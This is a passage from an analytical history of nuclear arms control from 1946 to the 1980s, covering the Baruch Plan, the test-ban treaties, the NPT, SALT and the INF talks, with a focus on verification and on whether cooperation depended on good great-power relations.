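Wallace made the sharpest criticism of the order of steps in the American plan. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the survey with valuable intelligence and all its bombs. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, was also about the order of steps, asking why the Americans should go on making bombs for most of the transition.

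Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal within three months, before anyone had tested whether the new committee could find a secret Soviet programme.

Compromise was hard because the two sides had different things to give up. In 1921 navies could scrap battleships on both sides in a fixed ratio, but in 1946 the United States had bombs to give up and the Soviet Union had secrets, which it could not take back once the Americans had learned them. Stopping American production on the first day would have narrowed the gap, but neither American plan promised that. The American government was rigid about this even when relations were somewhat better. When Byrnes left the passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

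### What inspectors might see

The atomic plan required extreme openness. Ownership by the Authority reduced the need to judge governments' intentions, but its staff would still have needed free access to the Soviet Union to prospect for uranium and check for hidden plants. Stalin had reason to see this access as dangerous in itself, because American generals were discussing an attack and a list of Soviet mines and reactors would have given their air force a list of targets. He also opposed foreign missions in general. His fear of giving military intelligence to a stronger enemy was more specific than the reluctance to give up sovereignty that *Cold War to Code War*, a case for international AI governance by the campaign group ControlAI, treats as the lesson of the failure.

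American officials had the same fear about inspectors in their own factories. In 1951, after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly and while its troops were fighting in Korea, the CIA considered what would happen if the two countries counted and checked each other's forces, including atomic weapons. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* starts from the conviction that Moscow would sign and carry out such an agreement in bad faith. It estimates that the United States would probably learn more at first, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it. The advantage would shift towards Moscow in later phases, as inspectors reached more sensitive matters.

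The CIA therefore wanted inspectors to count weapons and note their types and sizes, but not to examine how they worked. It wanted the census to exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, and both countries to take each step at the same time. Coe and Vaynman quote CIA analysts acknowledging that these limits would also reduce what Americans could learn about the Soviet Union. In a 1954 review, the CIA again warned that Moscow might exploit the system.

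This CIA assessment dates from five years after Baruch's speech, so it cannot show what American officials thought in 1946. It does show that the trade-off between transparency and security was not a Soviet excuse, because the CIA wanted much the same protection for American factories that Soviet delegates had wanted for their territory. In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the UN, the Soviet Union also acknowledged that until disarmament was complete, a government could use what inspectors found against the country they had inspected.

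### Would better relations have been enough?

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were deteriorating fast while Acheson's consultants worked. In February and March 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the deadline for leaving, and Winston Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. These events followed quarrels over Poland, Romania and Germany. Mistrust made every risk in the plan look larger, and a supporter of Gray would say that it was why the plan failed.

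But the bomb had been no easier to discuss when relations were better. In 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and President Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and open talks on control. Roosevelt's main response was to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly what the United States had built. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were stealing the secrets that the Americans would not share. Wartime allies are not necessarily friends, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that warmer relations alone would not have been enough to secure an agreement on international control.

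Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan either. The changes they think might have saved it are drastic. One is Stalin dying in late 1945, which one historian has suggested could have brought in successors readier to accommodate the United States. Others are far fewer clashes of interest in Europe and Asia, leaders much more frightened of an arms race, and rough equality between the two countries in nuclear and conventional strength, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. This last point contradicts the argument from hegemony.

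The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* contains translated cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mostly from the last three months of 1946. In October, Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and suggested adding permanent control with special inspection bodies to them. Stalin approved two days later.

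This concession offered less hope of compromise than it seemed to, because the new bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov presented the change to Stalin as an answer to criticism. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, concludes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but that this does not mean they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to keep the Americans from gaining politically from their atomic monopoly, and for that he needed a coherent alternative that he would not have to carry out.

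The cables begin after both sides had hardened their positions, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a more generous offer in 1945. They do show that the Soviet demand for a weapons ban before other controls hardly changed afterwards. In November 1948, when Western governments favoured quotas for atomic production, Moscow drafted instructions telling its delegates that quotas were useless unless the weapons were banned first.

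Even a friendlier Soviet government would have had to let foreigners search its territory, because the United States had no other way to verify its compliance. American intelligence knew so little about the Soviet programme that the 1949 test surprised most of its analysts. Before the talks failed, the Acheson–Lilienthal report had explained in March 1946 why ordinary inspection would not be enough, and Wallace had told Truman by July why Moscow would refuse to make the first concessions.

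## Nuclear test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1963–1996

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and neither would hand its arsenal to an international body. Diplomats turned to a smaller aim, a ban on test explosions, which would make new weapons harder to develop but leave existing ones in place. A ban would also stop the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

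The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it came into force two months later. A ban on all nuclear tests followed in 1996, when the Cold War was over and the United States was the only superpower, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

### Tests that outsiders could detect

A nuclear explosion in the air throws up radioactive particles that drift around the world. American aircraft carrying filters detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. The sound of an underwater explosion travels thousands of kilometres. An explosion in space leaves no debris to collect, but satellites can detect its burst of X-rays. The United States launched its first satellites designed for this a week after the 1963 treaty came into force, so for tests in space the signatories were relying partly on equipment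 they expected to have soon.

The rock around an underground nuclear test traps the debris, so distant observers can detect only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions of around five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American tests that autumn produced weaker tremors than the scientists had assumed. American physicists then worked out that a test could be concealed by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, which would shake the ground much less. This method is known as decoupling. The American and British governments concluded that a ban on underground tests would require teams to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet soil.

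Soviet leaders called on-site inspections spying. The Americans first asked for about twenty a year and by February 1963 had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet one that three or four would be enough, which the Americans denied. The two sides were as few as four visits a year apart, but they had also not agreed how large an area a team could search or who would choose the inspectors. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and his military chiefs opposed a complete ban.

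The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, except those that spread debris across a border. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It set up no inspectorate, so each government relied on its own instruments to check compliance. Earlier talks had failed for almost five years, but Averell Harriman, the American envoy, and his British and Soviet counterparts negotiated the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks.

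### Why 1963 and not 1962

Detection technology explains what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered better than it explains when it was agreed. The United States and Britain had offered a very similar partial ban in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Detection barely improved over the next eleven months, so something else must have changed Khrushchev's mind.

The failure in Cuba was one cause, and Germany was another. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that Khrushchev's ultimatums over Berlin were partly meant to signal alarm about a West German bomb. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought Moscow might see such a bomb as a reason for war. By mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a trade in which West Germany gave up any nuclear ambitions and the Soviet Union guaranteed Western rights in Berlin, but was unwilling to force it on the West Germans.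 The test ban achieved much the same result indirectly. A non-nuclear country that signed it would find a bomb far harder to develop, and the two superpowers understood that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone as long as West Germany stayed non-nuclear.

Relations between Moscow and Beijing were also collapsing. Chinese and Soviet party delegations were quarrelling in Moscow when Harriman arrived in July 1963, and the Chinese went home five days before he initialled the treaty. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme, or accept American action, but Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion. The treaty improved Soviet relations with the United States while Soviet relations with China, an ally, were getting worse, so great-power relations in 1963 were not calm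 overall.

Both superpowers also had less need for the banned tests, because they had just finished the busiest year of testing in history, with 178 explosions worldwide in 1962. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban could even increase the American lead, because American scientists were better at testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

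The Partial Test Ban Treaty made the superpowers give up a kind of testing that they were using heavily, so it meets the standard of making a state give up something it had. But weapons development continued underground, where about three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place, which weakens the claim that the treaty limited the arms race. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to restrain the two arsenals.

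### The hotline

During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline", which began working at the end of August. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

The hotline is good evidence that a frightening crisis can lead rivals to cooperate quickly. But it is weak evidence about cooperation on dangerous technology, because neither side gave up a weapon, revealed a secret or had to check on the other.

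### A treaty aimed at other countries

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body, inspect its civilian nuclear industry. In return, the treaty offers them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

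Those returns were smaller than they sound. Cameron cites research showing that Washington was wary of giving members more technical help or of cutting off important countries that stayed outside the treaty, such as Brazil. The disarmament article commits governments to pursue measures but not to conclude any. Many non-nuclear states accepted these terms because they mainly wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear too.

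The two superpowers wrote the central articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because both feared that nuclear weapons would spread. In October 1964 China exploded its first bomb. The CIA had described China as "near the margin of bare subsistence", so the test suggested that almost any determined government could build one. An American committee warned that if India and Egypt acquired nuclear weapons, West Germany and other European countries would probably follow. Soviet officials signalled publicly and privately that they shared this worry.

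West Germany was also the main obstacle. The United States had been planning a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give the West Germans a part in nuclear operations without a bomb of their own, and the Soviet Union wanted the plan dropped. In the second half of 1966, after further Chinese tests and signs that India was moving towards a weapon, both governments made concessions. The Americans quietly dropped the fleet. The Soviet Union accepted a NATO committee in which West Germany could discuss nuclear plans, and stopped demanding wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied forces trained to deliver American weapons in wartime.

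### Collusion and joint dominance

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines two familiar accounts of the NPT. In one, the nuclear powers act as a cartel and force everyone else to stay out. In the other, the treaty is a grand bargain that most countries join because it suits them. Coe and Vaynman argue that the cartel and the bargain depend on each other. Some governments will give up the bomb only under pressure, and pressure works only if the superpowers apply it together, since otherwise a threatened state can turn to the rival bloc for protection. But coercing dozens of countries would be too great a burden for the superpowers, so most countries have to comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the superpowers learned to collude because the early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their own alliances.

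Verdier reaches a similar result from a different starting point in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. He treats proliferation as many local contests in which two neighbours each arm for fear that the other will. In this model, the superpowers can hold the regime together with a mix of threats and bribes to individual states.

Cameron puts more weight on the superpowers' interest in staying dominant. He reads the treaties as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to remain the only two dominant states, and quotes the scholar Hedley Bull's judgement that the treaties served their interest in "the existing distribution of power". Several of their allies saw the treaties the same way and disliked them. West Germany did not ratify the NPT until 1975.

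This form of hegemony does not fit Kindleberger's idea of a single stabiliser, but it fits Keohane's suggestion that a few large states can lead together. It also helps to explain how hostile powers could agree, because the main burden of the NPT fell on countries outside the negotiating room. The Americans and Russians still had to adjust to each other, as the abandoned fleet shows, but neither had to scrap a warhead or admit an inspector.

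Enforcement is a stronger test of collusion than the drafting. After India's 1974 test, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, American satellites confirmed it, and Western pressure led South Africa to abandon the site. The United States also pressed its allies South Korea and Taiwan to drop work that could have led to a bomb. In 1982, one of the worst years of the later Cold War, American and Soviet officials began regular consultations on non-proliferation. But the collusion was selective, since the United States tolerated Israel's bomb and neither superpower stopped India or Pakistan.

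Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime greatly reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted. The treaty's effect is hard to judge. McNamara named West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel as likely candidates for the bomb. Four of the eight built it, all outside the treaty. This is consistent with an effective treaty, but also with one that mainly attracted governments that would have stayed non-nuclear anyway. The restraint of West Germany and Japan may owe more to American protection than to the NPT. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them. That gap is too wide for the regime to have been worthless, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the treaty.

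### China as target and member

The attempt to keep China from acquiring nuclear weapons failed before the NPT existed. Because China had tested a weapon before the treaty's 1967 cutoff, the NPT recognised it as a legitimate nuclear power, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Beijing nevertheless denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join for 24 years.

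The superpowers never managed to act together against China. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese–Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would respond to an attack on China's nuclear sites. This time the Americans gave no encouragement. Each superpower had raised the idea of an attack when it was more worried about China than the other was, and the other had reason to refuse. Collusion worked best against countries that had no bomb and depended on a superpower for protection.

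China joined the NPT in March 1992, a few months before France. By then it had much to gain from a treaty that recognised only five nuclear-weapon states, including China. It had also lost some of the reasons for its earlier hostility, since the Soviet Union had collapsed and relations with Washington, though damaged by the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, were far better than in the 1960s. The argument that cooperation depends on good great-power relations therefore fits China's accession better than it fits the 1968 treaty.

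### Did the easing come before the treaties?

Those who think good relations come before cooperation can argue that 1963 to 1968 was already a small détente. The order of events supports part of this argument.

| Date | Relations between Washington and Moscow | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| August 1962 | Tension over Berlin; Soviet missiles on their way to Cuba | Soviet Union rejects a partial test ban |
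| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | None |
| June 1963 | Kennedy's speech calling for a new attitude to the Soviet Union | Hotline memorandum |
| August 1963 | Thaw becomes visible | Partial test ban |
| 1965 | American bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally | Rival NPT drafts |
| Late 1966 | War in Vietnam escalating | Compromise over NATO |
| July 1968 | More than half a million American troops in Vietnam | NPT opens for signature |
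| August 1968 | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia | US ratification delayed |
| March 1970 | Détente under way | NPT enters into force |

Tensions had eased somewhat before the test ban. Khrushchev had given up confrontation over Cuba and Berlin, and Kennedy's speech was conciliatory. But that speech also announced the Moscow talks on a test ban, so the treaty negotiations were part of the easing. The evidence shows at most that both leaders wanted to reduce the danger before they signed, and that the signing made the change much clearer. An American sale of wheat to the Soviet Union followed in the autumn.

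The NPT fits less well with the view that cooperation depends on great-power relations. Its hardest compromise came in late 1966, when the Soviet Union was supplying the missiles that shot down American aircraft over North Vietnam. If relations had decided the outcome, the talks should have gone better in 1964 than in 1966. It helped that Europe was quieter than Asia by then, because the dispute over NATO was a European one. Relations also affected the timetable, since the US Senate postponed its vote after the invasion of Czechoslovakia and approved the treaty only in March 1969. The rivals needed to be able to talk and to set aside their most dangerous dispute for a while, but they did not need a general détente.

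### A complete ban in the best of times

Conditions in the 1990s were much better. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. In 1995 NPT members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), a commitment to negotiate a test ban was central to winning their consent.

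The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It also solved, on paper, the verification problem that had defeated negotiators in the early 1960s. A worldwide network of stations monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive material. A member that suspects cheating can request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agree. The United States, Russia and China all accepted this procedure, which suggests that better relations had reduced the fear of inspectors.

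Those inspectors cannot be sent because the treaty's conditions for entering into force have not been met. The 1963 ban needed ratification only by its three original parties, and the NPT needed three named governments and any 40 others. The CTBT needs all 44 states on a list of countries that took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted to ensure that the treaty bound India, Pakistan and Israel. India refused to be bound, objecting that the nuclear powers had set no date for disarming. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement, and supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

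President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents argued that the monitoring network would miss very small tests and that the country might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Party politics mattered too. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but Clinton's opponents would not agree to a delay on terms he could accept.

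Neither theory easily explains this vote. If dominant powers write rules for their own benefit, the United States should have welcomed a ban that froze its lead. It had carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, according to Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025). NATO's war over Kosovo had damaged relations with Russia and China that spring, but Russia ratified the treaty the following year. American predominance had helped to produce the treaty but did nothing to win the 19 missing votes. It may also have made it easier for senators to vote no, because no rival was strong enough to make them fear a new testing race.

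### The ban in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatures (Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026) and 179 ratifications (Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026). It cannot enter into force until 44 specified states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing parity with the United States.

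The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not legally in force, but North Korea is the only country definitely known to have tested since 1998, and it last did so in 2017. Countries have tested less since the treaty opened for signature in 1996 than they did in the decades after the 1963 ban, which was in force. Much of this restraint has come from national moratoria. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers decided for itself to stop testing and can decide to resume.

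Renewed rivalry has made a return to nuclear testing more likely. On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered American nuclear tests to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Vladimir Putin told his officials to study whether Russia should prepare its own tests, and the Kremlin then played down the instruction (The Moscow Times, 2025, *Putin Orders Preparations for Possible Nuclear Tests in Response to Trump*). That year the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which passed by 168 votes to 1. The Arms Control Association estimates that an underground test in Nevada would take at least three years to prepare.

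In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China called the charge a lie. The monitoring network had recorded two tiny tremors that day, twelve seconds apart, but Rusten quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, as saying that the network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That threshold is a tenth of what the scientists of 1958 hoped for, but smaller explosions could still go unidentified. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site to settle the matter.

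Some officials are looking for ways around the rule. Both Kimball and Rusten recommend voluntary measures at the old test sites, and Rusten suggests using instruments that measure neutrons to show whether an experiment has set off a chain reaction. In September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency announced that it had set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). The next month Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for visits to each other's nuclear sites. American officials had spent the previous year accusing China of cheating, which gave them a reason to ask for access.

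## US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on nuclear missiles, 1964–2026

The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit how many missiles the superpowers could build. Washington and Moscow first discussed such limits in 1964, and their last treaty imposing them expired in February 2026. In between, they bargained over much the same weapons through a thaw, détente, renewed hostility, the Soviet collapse, American predominance and a new rivalry.

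A missile needs a launcher, such as an underground silo, a submarine tube or a heavy lorry, and can carry one or more warheads. Many of the arguments about verification were over which of the three an outsider could count: missiles, launchers or warheads.

| Proposal or treaty | US relations with Moscow | Main terms | Means of checking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, 1964 | Partial thaw | Missiles, bombers and missile defences stay at existing numbers | Inspectors | Talks failed |
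| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Détente | No new missile launchers for five years | Satellites | Lapsed in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Détente | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | US left in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Détente failing | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites, missile test signals | Never in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Hostile when talks began, thawing at signature | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, satellites | US left in 2019 |
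| START I, 1991 | Thaw | 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Inspectors, exchanges of data, satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Workable | 1,700–2,200 warheads each | None of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Brief improvement | 1,550 warheads each | Inspectors until 2020, exchanges of data until 2023, satellites | Expired in 2026 |

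### The 1964 freeze

In January 1964, five months after the test ban was signed, President Johnson's government proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors. A secret American paper of 1963 had concluded that Soviet leaders mainly feared inspectors would gather information for an attack on Soviet missiles. Soviet leaders also objected to any authority on Soviet soil that they did not control.

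Archival papers that Coe and Vaynman collected show that the United States did not really want the inspectors either, although it had proposed them. Officials noted that checking the part of a missile that carries the warhead might reveal American designs. They decided that opening American missile factories was against the country's interests, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without the same access to Soviet factories.

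Verification was one obstacle to a freeze in 1964. Another was that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range weapons, so a freeze would have made the American lead permanent. Neither that lead nor the best relations in years produced a deal.

### When cheating does not pay

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain why such talks usually fail. In the model, one state might arm and the other watches it. An arms race wastes money, so both would gain if the first state held back and the second rewarded it with better terms in their other disputes. But the first state could take the reward and build the weapon in secret. If the secret programme succeeds, everyone can see the new weapon and the deal ends. Before then, the watching state may or may not detect the programme. If it does, the deal also ends, and the two states return to the arms race or war they would have had without it.

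A closed deal, one without inspectors, is possible when what a cheater risks losing is at least as large as what it hopes to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded, using only its own means.
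- S is what the two states together save by having a deal.
- k is the cost of one period of secret work.
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from having the weapon times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer and therefore the most it can take away. The cheater loses S if the work succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the watching state notices.

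The numbers in this example are invented. If δ is 0.95 and peace without arming is worth 1 unit per period to the two states together, lasting peace is worth 20. An arms race would leave the watching state with 12 and the arming state with 4, so a deal saves 4 (S). With the new weapon, the arming state could get 13, which is 9 more than it gets from the arms race (W − V). Secret work lowers its payoff by 0.05 per period and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 9 − 0.05, or about 0.81.

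If the watching state has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing, the expected punishment is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) × 4, or 0.55. This is less than 0.81, so cheating is worthwhile and no deal is possible. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected punishment rises to 1.41 and a deal can hold. The threshold is about 12 per cent. A deal can therefore hold even when detection is far from certain, but weapons that a state can build quickly require a much higher chance of detection. If each period of work had a 20 per cent chance of success, the threshold would be about 30 per cent.

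When satellites and spies cannot detect cheating reliably enough to deter it, inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but they also create a transparency–security trade-off. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal, so the inspected state will refuse to go that far. An open deal therefore needs a level of inspection high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state, and sometimes no such level exists.

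Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Gray thought that the political quarrel itself prevents agreement, but in Coe and Vaynman's model it does so only when the inspectors would learn too much. But the model assumes that the two sides can always find a way to divide the savings, which was often the hardest part of the missile talks.

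### Satellites and the agreements of 1972

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles. Its supporters reasoned that a country with effective defences might strike first, expecting to stop the weakened retaliation, and that its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm those defences.

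Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side relied on national technical means, the diplomatic term for satellites, radars and other instruments that a state can use without entering its rival's territory. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or to hide weapons from them.

The Americans had given up their demand for inspections and changed what they wanted to limit. The proposed freeze would have limited missiles, but satellites could not show how many a factory had made. SALT therefore limited launchers, such as silos, which were already easy to detect in satellite photographs.

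Satellites only partly explain why a freeze failed in 1964 and an agreement succeeded in 1972, though Coe and Vaynman credit them with the change. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile bases since 1960, but the pictures later improved and Washington became more willing to rely on them. By 1972 the Soviet Union also had more land-based launchers than the United States, so a freeze would no longer lock in an American lead. Relations had improved as well. Good satellites look necessary, because Moscow was still refusing inspectors, but their effect can't be separated from that of parity or détente on the basis of these two cases.

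Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, traces the détente of the 1970s to an unusual match between the needs of the two powers. The United States was overstretched by the Vietnam War, worried that West Germany was approaching the Eastern bloc on its own, and hoped to use China to balance Moscow. The Soviet leadership was confident after two decades of growth and wanted the United States to recognise it as an equal. Détente ended when those trends reversed.

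Sokov thinks people overestimate détente's role in bringing about arms control. On his account, both governments had already learned from the crises over Berlin and Cuba that trying to upset the balance was too dangerous. They then cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1967 their leaders discussed missile defence at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, two years before détente began. Détente was an attempt to change the rivalry, but arms control was meant only to make it safer. Sokov grants that détente probably helped to start the missile talks. The timing supports this, since the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of SALT until November 1969.

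### Seeking an advantage

Some American supporters of the ABM Treaty expected the rivalry to last and wanted to win it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay by Maurer, describes the argument inside Nixon's government. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a far better missile shield than the Soviet Union could build. They began with Safeguard, a twelve-site system. In August 1969 its first phase passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote.

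Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full missile defence system and began to favour a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States. The State Department also wanted strict limits, because it thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

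Then Congress seemed more willing to spend, and the Pentagon tried to change the bargain. It asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside missile silos. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality. But the Pentagon kept the right to research new kinds of defence, and it won a clause letting either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Kissinger had told Nixon that an agreement should preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

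The ABM Treaty is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. Hawks and doves supported the same text because each group expected to benefit, the doves at once and the hawks later. This helps explain how rivals can agree without trusting each other, but it is less useful for explaining when they agree, since both governments were also seeking an advantage in 1964. Coe and Vaynman add that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so that goal does not rule out a deal.

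The 1972 interim agreement soon became outdated because it did not count warheads, and the United States was already fitting several to each missile. According to Sokov, the Soviet Union had to overlook this to get a deal. But it tested its own multiple-warhead land-based missiles in 1973 and eventually put more warheads on each missile than the United States did.

### SALT II, a treaty without ratification

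President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It set equal ceilings for launchers and bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads. The talks had taken almost seven years, partly because the two sides disagreed over how to count cruise missiles launched from aircraft, which only the United States had.

The Senate debate over SALT II was largely about whether the government could catch the Soviet Union cheating. Earlier in 1979, the United States had lost the listening posts in northern Iran that it used to follow Soviet missile tests, after a revolution overthrew the Shah. Such a loss of monitoring should weaken an agreement already reached. But the final setback came from worsening relations, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The next month, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

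SALT II is the best evidence so far that cooperation depends on good relations, though it concerns ratification rather than the agreement itself. The treaty was never ratified, but both governments broadly kept to its limits for years, until the United States deliberately exceeded them in late 1986. President Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, yet he observed it through the worst period of the later Cold War. Each side could see the other's launchers and knew that the other could build more.

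### Two rounds on medium-range missiles

The next dispute was over missiles for a war in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, which could hit targets across Western Europe. NATO planned to respond with American missiles, including the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow with very little warning. Both sides' missiles travelled on lorries and could move at night, so satellites could not count them as they counted silos.

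In the first round of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), from 1980 to 1983, the Reagan administration called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials thought the purpose was to learn the strengths and weaknesses of their weapons. American officials gradually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised giving up inspections altogether.

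This trade-off made agreement harder, and Coe and Vaynman blame it for the failure of the first round, but the talks broke down over how to divide the benefits. Washington offered to cancel missiles it had not yet deployed if Moscow scrapped all of its existing ones, while Moscow wanted British and French missiles to count on the Western side. The two countries' leaders were also denouncing each other in public. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles were arriving in Western Europe.

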